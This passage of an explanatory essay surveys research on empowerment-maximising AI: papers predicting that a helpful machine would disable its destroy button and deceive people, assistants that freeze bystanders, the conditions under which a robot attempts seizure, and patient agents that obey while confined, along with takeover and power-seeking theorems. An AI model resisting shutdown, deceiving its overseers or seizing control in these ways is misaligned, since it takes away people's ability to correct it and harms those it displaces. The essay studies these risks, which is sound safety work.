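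Cannell is less specific about whose options count, and suggests that an AI might include animals, aliens or even the dead, depending on how broadly it recognises agents. Heitzig and Potham count humans' options, though they expect disputes about who qualifies as human. They don't count the machine's options, so nothing in $P$ directly limits the machine's own power.

### What Heitzig and Potham expect the machine to do

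The machine maximises this score only softly. It usually chooses the action with the best long-term score but sometimes takes another, and a parameter $\beta_r$ controls how often. If $\beta_r$ is 5 and the machine has only two actions, whose scores differ by one bit, it is 32 times as likely to choose the better one, so it takes the worse one about 3% of the time. The maximisation is soft because any formula for power will miss something, and a machine that pushed the formula to its limit might seriously damage whatever was missing.

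They tested the idea in a small grid world where a locked door stood between a person and their goal. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the person's way, without knowing where the person wanted to go. But as in Franzmeyer and colleagues' experiments, the robot had only one person to help and nothing to gain by overruling them.

Most of their other predictions come from simple models or informal reasoning:

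- **Confirmation.** The machine would sometimes ask people to confirm an order. If they give the wrong order one time in ten, asking once raises their discounted chance of getting what they want from 0.89 to 0.96. Asking twice lowers it slightly, because they may also slip when confirming.
- **Commitments.** The machine would promise to respond to certain commands in certain ways, since people can plan better when they know what it will do.
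- **Sharing.** It would usually split resources equally, unless concentrating them increased someone's power very steeply.
- **Menus.** It would limit how many options it offered, so as not to overwhelm people.

The limit on menus is weaker than it sounds. Suppose someone choosing between two items picks the one they want 95% of the time. With $\zeta = 2$, the formula recommends a menu of about 18 items, from which they would pick the one they want only 53% of the time. A higher $\zeta$ would give shorter menus.

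Some of the predictions are less welcome. The machine might deceive people about how others will behave if the truth would make them cooperate less. It might also gain more power than the people it helps. For instance, if it shared its research, some of the results might be useful only to a mind that could understand them.

The paper's prediction about off switches matters most for concentration of control. In its model, a robot has a pause button and a destroy button, and can disable either. In most cases it disables the destroy button, because people would permanently lose its help if they pressed it. It leaves the pause button working unless it expects people to use the buttons too often or to lose too much power while it is paused. People would become less able to stop such a machine as they came to depend on it more.

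Heitzig and Potham reply that the machine does these things only when they increase people's total power, so it isn't clear that they are undesirable. This assumes that the machine's estimate of that power is right, but people most need an off switch when the estimate is wrong. Their suggestion for reducing people's dependence on the machine is more promising. Designers could make the machine assume it has a small chance of breaking down and acting at random, or even of turning against people. It would then have a reason to prepare people to manage without it.

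### When helping one person disempowers another

Most assistants work for one person in places that other people also use. A manager's scheduling assistant might keep reserving the best meeting rooms and leave the rest of the team without one. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues studied this problem in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), using a set of small simulated worlds called Disempower-Grid.

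Each world is a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. A user and a bystander walk to their own goals, and each gets a new goal on arrival. An assistant learns to help the user, either by maximising the user's empowerment three steps ahead or by working out the user's goal and helping them reach it. Yang and colleagues then compare the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random. Any fall counts as disempowerment. (They measure effective empowerment, the kind that depends on how agents actually behave.)

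They generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant and found disempowerment in between 27% and 96% of them:

| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

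The assistant hindered the bystander without being told to. In one layout, it moved onto the bystander's goal and stayed there. In others, it built a narrow passage out of boxes and stood in it, or froze the bystander whenever they tried to move near the user.

The percentages depend on how Yang and colleagues set up the comparison. Their program boxes the user in at the start, so the user needs help. In one layout the bystander also starts out trapped, and the assistant leaves them there. This counts as disempowerment because a random assistant would sometimes free them by luck. The assistant has failed to help, but people might judge that less harshly than freezing someone.

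When the assistant was most capable, maximising the user's empowerment did much less harm than inferring the user's goal. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise and froze the bystander to remove it, whereas the empowerment-maximising assistant already expected the bystander to move at random. This explanation seems to conflict with the argument from prediction, which implies that random movement is exactly the kind of movement an empowerment-maximiser should try to stop. The estimate of the user's empowerment assumed that everyone would move at random in later steps, so it may have understated what the assistant could gain by freezing someone.

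The obvious remedy is to maximise the sum of both people's empowerment, and Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to do this in a further experiment with 110 layouts. An assistant that considered only the user had disempowered the bystander in 106 of these layouts, a far higher rate than in the main experiment. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest.

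As a result, the user reached their goals significantly less often, while the bystander reached theirs more often. Customers might therefore prefer an assistant that ignored everyone else. Yang and colleagues point out that nobody has a correct answer for how to weight the two people, and that an assistant in a crowd may not know what each bystander is able to do. The formula in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* would give more weight to people with less power, but using it would also require knowing what each person is able to do.

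### A coding assistant that knows when to stop

The best evidence from real users comes from programming. Coding assistants often suggest a long block of code that starts well and then goes wrong, and the programmer has to find and fix the mistake. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write only the predictable part and leave the next real decision to the programmer.

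Ellis and colleagues reason that someone typing routine code has little empowerment, because anybody could guess what they will type next. If the assistant types it for them, their next action makes more difference to the program. To decide where the assistant should stop, the researchers took programs that people had written and used a language model to estimate how likely each continuation was. They trained the assistant on the longest continuation whose total probability stayed above a threshold. If the threshold were one half and each token (a short chunk of text) were 90% likely, the assistant would learn to write six tokens and stop, because a seventh would lower the total probability to 48%.

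*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes a study of 18 people, 78% of whom preferred this assistant to a strong alternative. Participants accepted its suggestions 31% more often and deleted 26% less of what they had accepted. When another language model played the programmer, the success rate on difficult problems was on average 192% higher with this assistant than with a conventionally trained one. The paper's summary interprets the preference as people liking an assistant that does the easy work and leaves them the interesting part.

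The preference is probably real, but its size is hard to estimate precisely. The 78% figure represents 14 of 18 participants, with a 95% confidence interval of about 52% to 94%. The study does show that an idea from empowerment research can improve a practical tool without anyone having to tell it what they want.

The study of the coding assistant can't show whether a capable AI that maximised people's options would leave them in control. The assistant learned by imitating text people had already written, and never searched for ways to increase anyone's power. It could only suggest code, which the programmer was free to reject. It had no resources to gather and no off switch to disable, and the study measured its effects only on the programmer.

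## Whether one agent's gain in options is another's loss

A machine that maximises its own options threatens people's control only if its gains come at their expense or leave them unable to resist it. Only some control is rivalrous, meaning that one agent can gain it only if another loses it. The machine's score counts rivalrous and non-rivalrous control in the same way.

### Two lamps

Suppose a robot and a person share a house with two lamps, and each has the only switch for one lamp. Each can choose between two outcomes, so each has 1 bit of empowerment. The robot could increase its empowerment by taking the person's switch. Or they could open a locked room that contains two more lamps.

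| Arrangement | Robot | Person |
|---|---|---|
| One lamp each | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| The robot takes both switches | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| They open the room and take one new lamp each | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| They open the room and the robot takes both new lamps | 3 bits | 1 bit |
| They open the room and the robot takes all four lamps | 4 bits | 0 bits |

The robot gets 2 bits whether it takes the person's switch or shares the new room. If only its own score counted, it would have no reason to prefer either action, although taking the switch leaves the person with no choice and sharing the room doubles their options.

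When the robot takes both new lamps, the person still has the 1 bit of empowerment they started with. But if the new lamps light the only road out of town, the robot decides whether anyone can travel at night. So control can become concentrated even if nobody's empowerment falls.

### One lamp with two switches

When two agents want to control the same lamp, giving them access to more rooms doesn't resolve the conflict. Salge and Polani write that "Controllability of a specific shared variable in the environment is a limited resource". If one agent has full control of something, the other has none. In their safety-stop simulation, the person gains control over the robot's position as the robot loses it.

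Partial control is more complicated. Suppose a staircase lamp has two switches, one controlled by a robot and the other by a person, and pressing either one reverses the lamp. Each evening, both decide whether to press without seeing what the other does. Each has 1 bit of empowerment as long as the other leaves their switch alone, so both can have the full bit at once if neither presses. If the person starts pressing at random, the robot's empowerment falls to zero.

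In *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, Stavrianos proves a related result about agents with opposed goals. The result uses a version of POWER that measures how well a player could do, on average over its possible goals, if the other players kept to their present strategies. Suppose the staircase lamp is off at first, and the robot wants the staircase lit while the person wants it dark. Exactly one of them gets their way each evening, so if success counts as 1 and failure as 0, their rewards add up to 1.

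- If neither ever presses, the person is certain to get darkness, and the robot could be certain of light by starting to press. Each has a POWER of 1, so the total is 2.
- If each presses half the time at random, neither can do better than an even chance. Each has a POWER of ½, so the total is 1.

Stavrianos shows that in any game where the rewards add up to a fixed total, the players' combined POWER is at least that total. It equals the total only when every player is doing as well as they can against the others, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. POWER therefore becomes scarcer as play improves, because when a player stops making mistakes, the others have fewer mistakes to exploit.

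One commenter found the theorem rather obvious, since better play in such a game leaves opponents less room. A larger limitation is that the theorem assumes the players' interests are completely opposed. Stavrianos suspects that if all the players wanted the same thing, their combined POWER would be as high as possible. The theorem describes what happens when control is rivalrous, but it can't be used to determine how much control is rivalrous.

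### Two discs and a string

Wissner-Gross and Freer simulated a situation in which both agents gained. They based it on tests in which pairs of chimpanzees, rooks or elephants must pull both ends of a rope at the same time to get an object. Two large discs represented the animals, each in its own compartment with a small handle. A string joined the handles and ran round a bar that held a third disc, which neither large disc could reach.

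A separate causal entropic force drove each of the two large discs. They lined up and pushed down on their handles together, which brought the third disc within reach, and then both knocked it about.

Several features of the set-up favoured cooperation. Pulling together put much more force on the bar than pulling alone or out of time. The discs also started from uneven positions, so they had to coordinate when they began or the string would slip out of reach of one disc. Once the third disc arrived, both of the others could use it. The compartments kept the two apart, so neither could push the other aside.

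The quantity that drove the discs also favoured cooperation, because Wissner-Gross and Freer measured the diversity of paths open to the whole system, including both discs. If one disc had trapped the other, it would have reduced the diversity it was being pushed to increase. The discs therefore had something close to a shared goal, although a separate force pushed each of them.

A purely selfish option-maximiser might still have pulled the string, because it had no other way to reach the third disc. But it would have had no reason to share the disc afterwards. The simulation shows that option-maximisers can cooperate when they need each other and cannot fight, but this is weak evidence that they would cooperate with people in general.

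### Several option-maximisers in one world

In *Maximization of Potential Information Flow as a Universal Utility for Collective Behaviour*, Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv (2007) asked when agents gain empowerment by being together. They put two agents, each with a rigid body that could block the other's moves, on an eight-by-eight grid whose opposite edges joined up. They varied the size of these bodies and how much each agent could sense of the other's position.

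Getting in each other's way increased both agents' empowerment, up to a point, but only if they could sense each other. This is probably because the researchers scored agents that chose their moves without regard to where they were. In an empty world without edges, such an agent's final position gives no information about which way it moved. Another agent gives the world some structure, so moves have more recognisable effects.

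With up to about a hundred agents on a grid, empowerment was highest at a moderate level of crowding. Agents with few neighbours had little structure to use, and agents in a dense crowd could hardly move.

The agents in these two experiments didn't try to increase their empowerment. In a third experiment, 1,000 agents on a larger grid each tried to increase their own empowerment without considering the others'. They formed dense clusters, some with a ring of agents around them like a membrane. Empowerment sometimes rose quickly as a structure formed, but the structures didn't last.

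These results show that selfish option-seeking doesn't have to mean competing for a fixed total. But each of the 1,000 agents could sense only how many others were nearby, so its neighbours were the only thing it could control. Empowerment also stayed below a hundredth of a bit. The agents were all equally strong, whereas the argument that option-seeking is dangerous concerns an agent much stronger than the rest.

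*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* directly varies the strength of two agents, each controlling a simulated pendulum. An elastic tendon joins the pendulums' tips. Each agent can turn only its own hinge, and its empowerment measures how well it can control its own angle. Each agent treats the other's actions as noise.

When one agent was much stronger, it usually swung upright and stayed there, holding the weaker one back through the tendon. When the two were similarly strong, both could reach the upright position together, but each then generally had less empowerment than an agent that dominated a weak partner. The near-equals therefore cooperated because neither was strong enough to dominate the other, not because cooperation was the best outcome for either.

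Each agent chose its next move as if the other would do nothing, and neither negotiated or made threats. The stronger one restrained its partner just by pulling itself upright, so an option-maximiser can dominate another without planning to.

When the right-hand agent maximised the left-hand agent's empowerment instead of its own, the left-hand agent got upright in many cases where it had been too weak to do so alone. The left-hand agent now benefited from the right-hand agent's extra strength.

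The same method gave a different result in a flock of 125 agents, each trying to keep control of its own direction. Under ordinary flocking rules, the agents all came to move in one direction, and their average empowerment fell. Agents that maximised their own empowerment split into two streams moving in opposite directions, and their average stayed much higher. In a flock of 100, all but one of the agents maximised the empowerment of a single leader. The leader's empowerment rose, while the others lined up and gave up much of their own freedom of direction. An unselfish goal can therefore also concentrate control if it serves only one agent. Similarly, the assistants that Yang and colleagues studied restricted bystanders while helping a single user.

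### Agents with unrelated goals

In *Instrumental convergence*, Harris and simonsdsuo (2022) studied two agents, one representing a human and the other a powerful AI, that valued options only as a means to their goals. Each had many randomly chosen goals. The human first learned to pursue its goals as if it were alone in nature. The AI then learned its best response to the human's behaviour, which stayed fixed to represent an AI that learns so much faster than people that they seem to stand still.

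The researchers put both agents in a maze of 31 cells and calculated each one's POWER for every pair of positions. Although the agents' goals were unrelated, positions that gave one agent more POWER tended to give the other less. Harris concludes from the whole series of experiments that agents without competing goals still tend to compete over the means of achieving them, at least in the settings tried.

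| | Agents can pass through each other | Agents can block each other |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted agents | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted agents | −0.32 | −0.45 |

The human and the AI competed even though they could pass through each other, probably because each goal gave a random reward to every pair of positions, so the human's reward depended on the AI's position as well as its own. Suppose the human can move to either of two cells, and rewards range evenly from 0 to 1. If the AI is certain to stay put, the better choice is worth 0.67 on average. If the AI is equally likely to be in either of two places, each choice could bring either of two rewards, and the better choice is worth only 0.62 on average. The human therefore does worse when the AI has more places to go. The AI's POWER hardly depended on the human's position, which fits this explanation, because the AI had learned exactly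 how the human would behave and so didn't face the same uncertainty.

This reverses the argument from prediction. Here a person loses control because the machine is hard for them to predict, while it predicts them perfectly.

When Harris and simonsdsuo stopped the agents from sharing a cell, the short-sighted ones competed less, because both did badly when next to each other and so had a common interest in staying apart. The far-sighted ones competed more, and the AI's POWER was highest where it was nearly able to trap the human in a dead-end corridor. Trapping the human was useful partly because the AI's random goals also covered the human's position, so an AI that didn't care where people were would have gained less from it. But an option-maximiser that counted people's movements among its outcomes would want the power to block the corridor, because that would give it more outcomes to choose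 from.

More capable agents don't always compete more. Fortune (2017) reported on experiments at Google with agents that earned ordinary rewards. In an apple-collecting game, the agents attacked each other when apples were scarce, and those capable of more complex strategies attacked more often regardless of how many apples there were. In a hunting game with a shared reward, the more capable agents were more likely to cooperate. Greater ability seems to have strengthened whichever behaviour the game rewarded.

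### Why AI gains need not be human losses

Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, predicts that AIs with badly specified goals would take resources from people, because "There are only so many resources to go around." The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, examines this step from AI power to human loss, which gets much less attention than whether AIs would seek power at all.

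Bales distinguishes power *over* someone, which is the ability to make them do what they otherwise wouldn't, from power *to* do things. If one agent holds illegitimate power over another, the other is disempowered by definition. But an agent can gain power to do things without disempowering anyone else. A researcher who cures cancer may become rich and able to do much more, and the patients can do more too.

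The usual arguments for instrumental convergence concern power to do things. An AI that gains this kind of power does not automatically take power from people, as it would if it gained power over them. Empowerment also measures what an agent can do, so a high score for an option-maximiser does not by itself show that people have lost power.

There are two ways to repair the argument. An AI might seek power over people because it wants their labour or fears their interference. Or it might harm them as a side effect of getting or using its other powers, for instance by taking land they need or making the world less habitable. How much people lose depends on which of three things happens:

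- The AI rules them.
- They can no longer build decent daily lives.
- Humanity no longer has a say in where civilisation is heading.

People could lose influence while keeping nearly everything they have now. Bales imagines humanity running most of the Earth while AIs settle the rest of the galaxy, and leaves it partly open whether this would count as disempowerment. This case resembles the house in which the robot took both new lamps without taking any of the person's.

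Bales lists several further claims that would strengthen the argument for radical disempowerment, though not all of them have to be true. Some are that AIs would pursue goals that are large in scale, reward power and don't protect people. A pure option-maximiser with a long horizon more or less fits this description by design. Others are that AIs would be much more capable than people, more numerous, and already in charge of a great deal because people had put them there.

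The remaining claims depend on circumstances, so they don't follow from the AI being an option-maximiser. People would have to lose something when the AI gets what it wants. For the AI to want power over people, they would also have to be useful or threatening to it, and force would have to work better than trade. Bales considers the existing arguments for radical disempowerment speculative.

### When gains become concentrated control

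An option-maximiser is most likely to concentrate control if it seeks things that people need, its gains help it gain more, nobody can stop it, and seizing things gives it more options than cooperating. A growing lead over everyone else affects each of these conditions differently.

A more capable agent can create more options for everyone. It might invent a better way to mine metal, for example, and leave everyone with more. But it would also find uses for things it had previously ignored, including land that people live on. And however capable it is, its control over a shared outcome still limits everyone else's. If a town has one electricity grid, people and an AI can't both have the final say over when it is on.

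Gains compound when what an agent already has helps it get more. Any compounding has to come from how the world works, because in the empowerment formula the tenth lamp adds as much as the first. Bales describes two possible loops, one in which AI helps to build better AI and another in which profits pay for more research, though diminishing returns could weaken both. Compounding concentrates control only if some agents grow faster than others. If two agents start level and one grows by 10% a year while the other grows by 5%, the faster one has about ten times as much after 50 years, even if it never takes anything from the other. If its lead also speeds up its growth, the gap widens faster.

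People's ability to resist will probably weaken as the AI's lead grows. Bales points out that people could use AIs they still controlled to help them retaliate against an AI that used force. If several AIs were competing, people could also ally with some against others. But Stavrianos's theorem shows that part of anyone's power comes from being able to exploit an opponent's mistakes, and a more capable AI would make fewer. Weapons that could survive an attack might deter even a much stronger AI, unless it could disable them.

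Whether seizure pays depends on its chance of success, $p$. Suppose the robot ends up switched off, with 0 bits, if it tries to seize the lamps and fails. A robot that maximises its expected empowerment will try if

$$p \times \mathfrak{E}_{\text{seize}} > \mathfrak{E}_{\text{cooperate}}.$$

When the robot and the person have one lamp each, seizing the person's switch gives the robot 2 bits if it succeeds, and leaving the person alone gives it 1, so it tries if its chance of success is better than one half. If the locked room opens only when both of them push the door, cooperating is worth 2 bits. Seizing the switch first can't be worth more than that, so the robot cooperates. But once the room is open and each has two lamps, seizing all four is worth 4 bits, and the robot will again try if its chance is better than one half. The person is safe only while the robot needs help with the door,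 so someone whose help it needed every day would be much safer.

A growing lead increases $p$ and makes people's help less valuable. Bales notes that a sufficiently capable AI would have less reason to rule people, because it would gain little from their labour and have little to fear from them. Power over people is most attractive to an AI in what Bales calls a "Goldilocks zone", where it is strong enough to overpower them but still needs or fears them. Beyond that zone, it might leave people alone, but if it wanted the resources they depend on, the risk of losing their help would no longer deter it from taking those resources.

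## How the time horizon and the definition of an option change the behaviour

A robot that maximises its future choices may gain more by seizing a lamp or by sharing one, depending on how far ahead it looks and what it counts as an outcome. The designer chooses both, so two such robots can behave very differently in the same house.

### A door five steps away

Suppose an agent stands in a long corridor with a door in the side wall, five steps away. At each step it can move one cell either way or stay put, and from the doorway it can step into any of 100 long, narrow rooms. If it looks only three steps ahead, it counts seven reachable cells from where it stands and seven from either neighbouring cell, so it has no reason to move. It would notice the rooms only if it happened to come within three steps of the door.

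An agent that looks ten steps ahead can reach 21 cells of corridor. It can also reach five cells in each of the 100 rooms, because it would have four steps left after entering one. That makes 521 cells, or 9.03 bits. The total rises to 621 cells one step nearer the door, and to 1,021 in the doorway. The agent walks to the doorway and stops there, because entering any one room would put the others further away.

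A short horizon can also make confinement cost nothing. Salge and colleagues point out that an agent looking one step ahead has the same empowerment in a locked room with walls one step away as in an open field. If the room is three cells by three and the agent stands in the middle, the cost of confinement grows with the horizon:

| Steps ahead | Locked room | Open field | Cost of confinement |
|---|---|---|---|
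| 1 | 2.32 bits | 2.32 bits | 0 bits |
| 2 | 3.17 bits | 3.70 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 3 | 3.17 bits | 4.64 bits | 1.47 bits |
| 10 | 3.17 bits | 7.79 bits | 4.62 bits |

### What short-sighted agents miss

Agents with short time horizons are not necessarily safe to be near. The companion in the dungeon game looked only two or three steps ahead, and it sometimes shot its player. Salge told Quanta Magazine that if the player had ten health points, the companion "wasn't really concerned" about losing the first eight or nine. A player with two points left could make the same moves over the next few steps as a player with ten, so the companion's score was the same whether or not it fired.

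The researchers fixed this by making injured players less able to act, so damage affected the score immediately. Salge thought a much longer look-ahead would also have worked, because the companion would have foreseen that the player might need the points later.

Short-sighted agents can also complete large projects. In an experiment by Salge and colleagues, an agent in a world of blocks scored each situation by how much it could do from there in 15 steps, but it looked only one step ahead for a better situation. It still built a bridge, apparently because each step of the work raised its score a little. Other runs produced an island in a lava flow and a set of tunnels.

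*Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* describes this kind of agent as climbing a landscape until it reaches a local maximum, where every neighbouring situation offers fewer options. The agent could accumulate a great deal of control if each step immediately increased its options, but it wouldn't give up options now to gain more later.

### Patience

An agent that plans further ahead can give up some empowerment now to gain more later. *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2015) suggests using value iteration, a standard planning method, to maximise empowerment over the long term, possibly with later empowerment discounted. The discount factor $\gamma$ then determines how much weight the agent gives to later empowerment.

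Suppose an agent has 3 bits of empowerment where it stands. A tunnel takes ten steps to cross and leaves it only 1 bit while it is inside, but it will have 10 bits at the far end for good. Going through is worthwhile if

$$1 + 9\gamma^{10} > 3,$$

which means that $\gamma$ must be above about 0.86. For a tunnel of 100 steps, it must be above about 0.985. If the tunnel stands for years of obeying people, a patient agent's obedience would be poor evidence of what it would do afterwards.

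Cannell claims more generally in *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022) that as agents discount the future less, the best plans for "all relevant utility functions" converge on the plan that maximises the agent's ability to steer the long-term future.

This is true only if "relevant" excludes a lot. An agent whose only goal is to be switched off by next Tuesday has no use for the long-term future, however patient it is. For an option-maximiser, the claim is nearly true by definition, because its goal is already to be able to steer the future. Patience makes it willing to wait, and if it compared plans only by their long-run average, it would accept any finite period of confinement in return for any permanent gain.

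In a reply included in Byrnes's *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety* (2022), Cannell also expects patient agents to be more successful in the long run. If so, competition would favour them over short-sighted ones.

### What counts as an outcome

Salge and colleagues describe an agent on a floor with a box in the middle. If the agent can both push the box and sense where it is, it has the most empowerment near the box, because it can leave the box in different places. If it can push the box but not sense it, its empowerment is the same at every position. A box that can't be moved lowers empowerment nearby, whether or not the agent can sense it, because it blocks the agent's movement.

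A designer might therefore try leaving people out of the outcomes that an option-maximising AI counts. The AI would then gain nothing just from being able to steer them. But it would still have a reason to remove anyone who blocked its path, and its objective would give no weight to where they ended up.

If the agent counts each different observation it can produce as an option, it can score highly while affecting almost nothing else. Cannell's *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* gives the examples of a mirror, which shows a different image for each of the agent's movements, and an "echo" command, which repeats whatever the agent types. Echoing a 5,000-bit message scores 5,000 times as much as the one-bit decision of whether a city has electricity. Such an agent might seek little control beyond a mirror and a power supply, but it would have a reason to defend both.

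Cannell prefers to count states of the world instead of observations. This measures power better, but gives the agent more reason to seek it. It also doesn't completely close the loophole, because the contents of a hard disk are part of the state of the world. An agent that can write any 5,000 bits to a disk has 5,000 bits of control over the world, unless the designer decides that disks don't count.

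The designer must also decide which actions count as options. As the cryptocurrency example showed, an agent that counts every message it could type treats a fortune as already within reach, because one of those messages contains the key. Stealing the key would therefore add nothing to its score, even though the key is typically 256 bits long and the agent would have only a 1 in $2^{256}$ chance of guessing it.

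Cannell's remedy counts only what the agent could work out how to do, so learning the key would add options, as would learning a password or acquiring more computing power. Cannell sees this as an advantage because it would explain why an agent that seeks empowerment is also curious, but it would also give the agent a reason to steal secrets.

### When every situation scores the same

An agent that treats every sequence of actions as a different outcome has no reason to prefer one situation to another. Suppose the agent on the grid remembers each of its moves and counts the memory as part of the outcome. All 25 two-step sequences then lead to different outcomes, even in a corner where many of them run into a wall, so the agent scores 4.64 bits everywhere.

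A long horizon can have the same effect in a small world. In the ten-by-ten maze, an agent that looks 100 steps ahead can reach every cell from any other, so it scores 6.64 bits wherever it stands. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because nothing in the world makes a difference to an all-powerful agent. A related problem, which the experiments in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* had to avoid, arises when the agent's model contains too little noise. Every outcome then counts as distinct, and empowerment is close to its maximum everywhere.

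An agent with a flat score like this would have no reason to gather control, but a small change to its memory, horizon or noise could give it one.

Kappen's objection to causal entropic forces has a similar basis. His proof is short. Take a system with one coordinate that moves in steps:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + f(x_t) + \xi_t.$$

Here $f$ is the system's ordinary motion and $\xi_t$ is a random kick from a bell curve with variance $\nu$. Once $x_t$ is known, the only uncertainty about $x_{t+1}$ comes from the kick, whose entropy is $\tfrac12\ln(2\pi e\nu)$. The entropy of a path of $T$ steps is the sum of these terms:

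$$S(x_0) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\tfrac12\ln(2\pi e\nu) = \tfrac{T}{2}\ln(2\pi e\nu).$$

The starting point $x_0$ doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so the force is zero. In effect, the path records every kick, just as the agent's memory recorded every move. *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024) also states that when the fluctuations don't depend on the state, their size determines the entropy of the paths.

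Shortening the steps doesn't restore the force, because the path entropy diverges as the step length approaches zero. Kappen notes that a *relative* entropy, which compares the system's paths with those of a reference system, could depend on the starting point and produce a force. But Wissner-Gross and Freer don't specify a reference system.

The answer may depend on what the path includes when the particle bounces off a wall. Kappen argues that bouncing makes no difference, which is right if the path includes the particle's direction of travel as well as its position. If it includes only position, a particle touching a wall can reach the same place after a kick away from the wall or an equal kick into it. This removes one bit of entropy from its next step, so the force pushes it away from the wall. This fits Kappen's exception for systems with hidden parts, but would extend that exception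 to the particle in the box, which he thought it didn't cover.

Kappen's proof doesn't cover every version of causal path entropy. *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) replaces continuous motion with a branching tree of choices and treats every complete path as equally likely. Some starting points lead to more branches than others, so the entropy can vary. *Resilience as pathway diversity* (2019), which uses the measure to describe poverty traps, also works with separate states and requires the modeller to specify what agents can do. These versions measure something different, so they don't refute Kappen, but they show that the general idea can survive his objection.

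### What the logarithm does

Doubling the number of outcomes an agent can reach always adds one bit, whether it goes from one outcome to two or from a million to two million. Each extra outcome therefore adds less than the one before. An eleventh outcome adds 0.14 bits, and a 1,001st adds 0.0014.

An agent's returns diminish when it collects alternatives such as places, because it can be in only one at a time and each new one adds a single outcome. Its returns don't diminish when it collects things it can control independently, such as lamps, factories or bank accounts. In the earlier result, a tenth lamp adds as much as the first because the agent can combine each of its settings with every setting of the other lamps, which doubles the number of outcomes.

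Diminishing returns don't restrain a strict maximiser in a world without risk. It will take a gain of 0.0014 bits if nothing better is available, because the logarithm makes gains smaller without changing which situation ranks highest.

Diminishing returns restrain an agent that incurs a penalty for each thing it acquires. When researchers used simulated evolution to find the sensors that gave an agent the most empowerment, they applied a small penalty for each sensor, so a new one had to add enough empowerment to outweigh it. With a penalty of 0.01 bits per place, an agent would stop at 144 places, because the next would add less than that. It would never stop acquiring lamps at the same penalty, because each lamp adds a full bit.

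The logarithm also makes an agent more cautious about gambling. Suppose it has 1,024 outcomes within reach, or 10 bits, and could try to seize something that would give it 1,048,576, or 20 bits. If it fails, people switch it off. An agent that maximises expected bits will try only if its chance of success is above one half, whereas one that maximises the expected number of outcomes will try if the chance is above about one in a thousand.

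### Limits on the agent's own option-seeking

A designer could cap the score so that the agent gets no credit above, say, 10 bits. An agent that was certain of its 10 bits would stop acquiring resources, but real machines face risks. Suppose it relies on a generator that has a 1% chance of failing and leaving it with nothing, so it expects 9.9 bits. A second, independent generator raises this to 9.999 bits, and a third to 9.99999. A strict maximiser would keep adding backups to protect the options it has rather than to gain more.

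If the agent lost 0.01 bits for each generator, it would stop at two generators. But a cap limits how many options an agent seeks, regardless of how important they are. Even with a cap of 1 bit, an agent could choose to control whether a city has electricity.

Short horizons have an advantage, because a machine that looks only an hour ahead won't prepare for a shutdown next month. But it also won't value the repairs people would do next month, so it loses one of its main reasons to cooperate with them. It may also still do slow harm or build up control step by step, as the game companion and the bridge-builder did.

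Designers also have a practical reason to extend the horizon. In *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025), agents that first learned to seek empowerment then learned specific goals faster. The benefit was smaller when the horizon was short, but performance also suffered when it was too long.

For now, limits on computation keep horizons short. With five possible moves at each step, there are 3,125 sequences of five steps and nearly 10 million of ten, which is why Mylonas and Moreno-Bote stopped at five. But Salge and colleagues describe a shortcut that extends only the most useful sequences, so these limits may not be a lasting safeguard.

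A fixed end date differs from a short horizon, which moves forward with the agent and never runs out. In the exchange with Byrnes, Cannell imagines an AI that maximises people's empowerment in 2048 and doesn't care how they use it in 2049. Byrnes agrees that this AI would have no reason to stop people from wanting to use their power later. Similarly, an AI that maximised its own options until a fixed date would have no reason to keep control afterwards. It would still have a strong reason to keep control until then, and it would ignore any damage that appeared later.

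Heitzig and Potham propose soft maximisation for a machine that serves people. It makes the agent more likely to choose the best-scoring plan than any other single plan, but not certain to. Suppose an agent is twice as likely to choose one plan as another if that plan leaves twice as many outcomes within reach. It has 1,000 harmless plans that would each leave 1,000 outcomes within reach, and one plan to seize control that would leave 32,000. It seizes control about 3% of the time. If seizing control would leave a billion outcomes within reach, it does so 99.9% of the time.

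Even at 3% per decision, the agent has a 96% chance of trying to seize control at least once over 100 such decisions. Choosing at random would reduce that chance to about 10%, but the agent would then be no more likely to choose a useful plan than a useless one.

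## What the power-seeking theorems prove and leave out

An option-maximiser seeks options because a designer gave it that goal, and few designers would. The danger would be much wider if agents with ordinary goals sought options too. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* that, under certain conditions, most goals give an agent a reason to keep its options open. Hayashi and Takahashi tried to show that an ideal agent would value empowerment for its own sake. The theorems are more modest because they concern agents that use options to achieve other goals.

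### A fork with three endings

The theorems are about Markov decision processes, a standard model of an agent that acts step by step. The model has a finite set of states and a set of actions, and the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and the action taken. A reward function $R$ gives each state a number for how much the agent's goal favours it. A policy fixes which action the agent takes in each state. An optimal policy maximises the expected total reward, with later rewards reduced by a discount factor $\gamma$.

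Suppose an agent stands at a fork. The left branch leads to a single end state, where the agent stays for good. The right branch leads to a second fork, where the agent can choose either of two end states. We don't know the agent's goal, so we draw each end state's reward independently from the same distribution, such as the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. If the agent is very patient, only the end state matters. Each of the three is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the agent goes right in two cases out of three, even though its goal places no value on having a choice.

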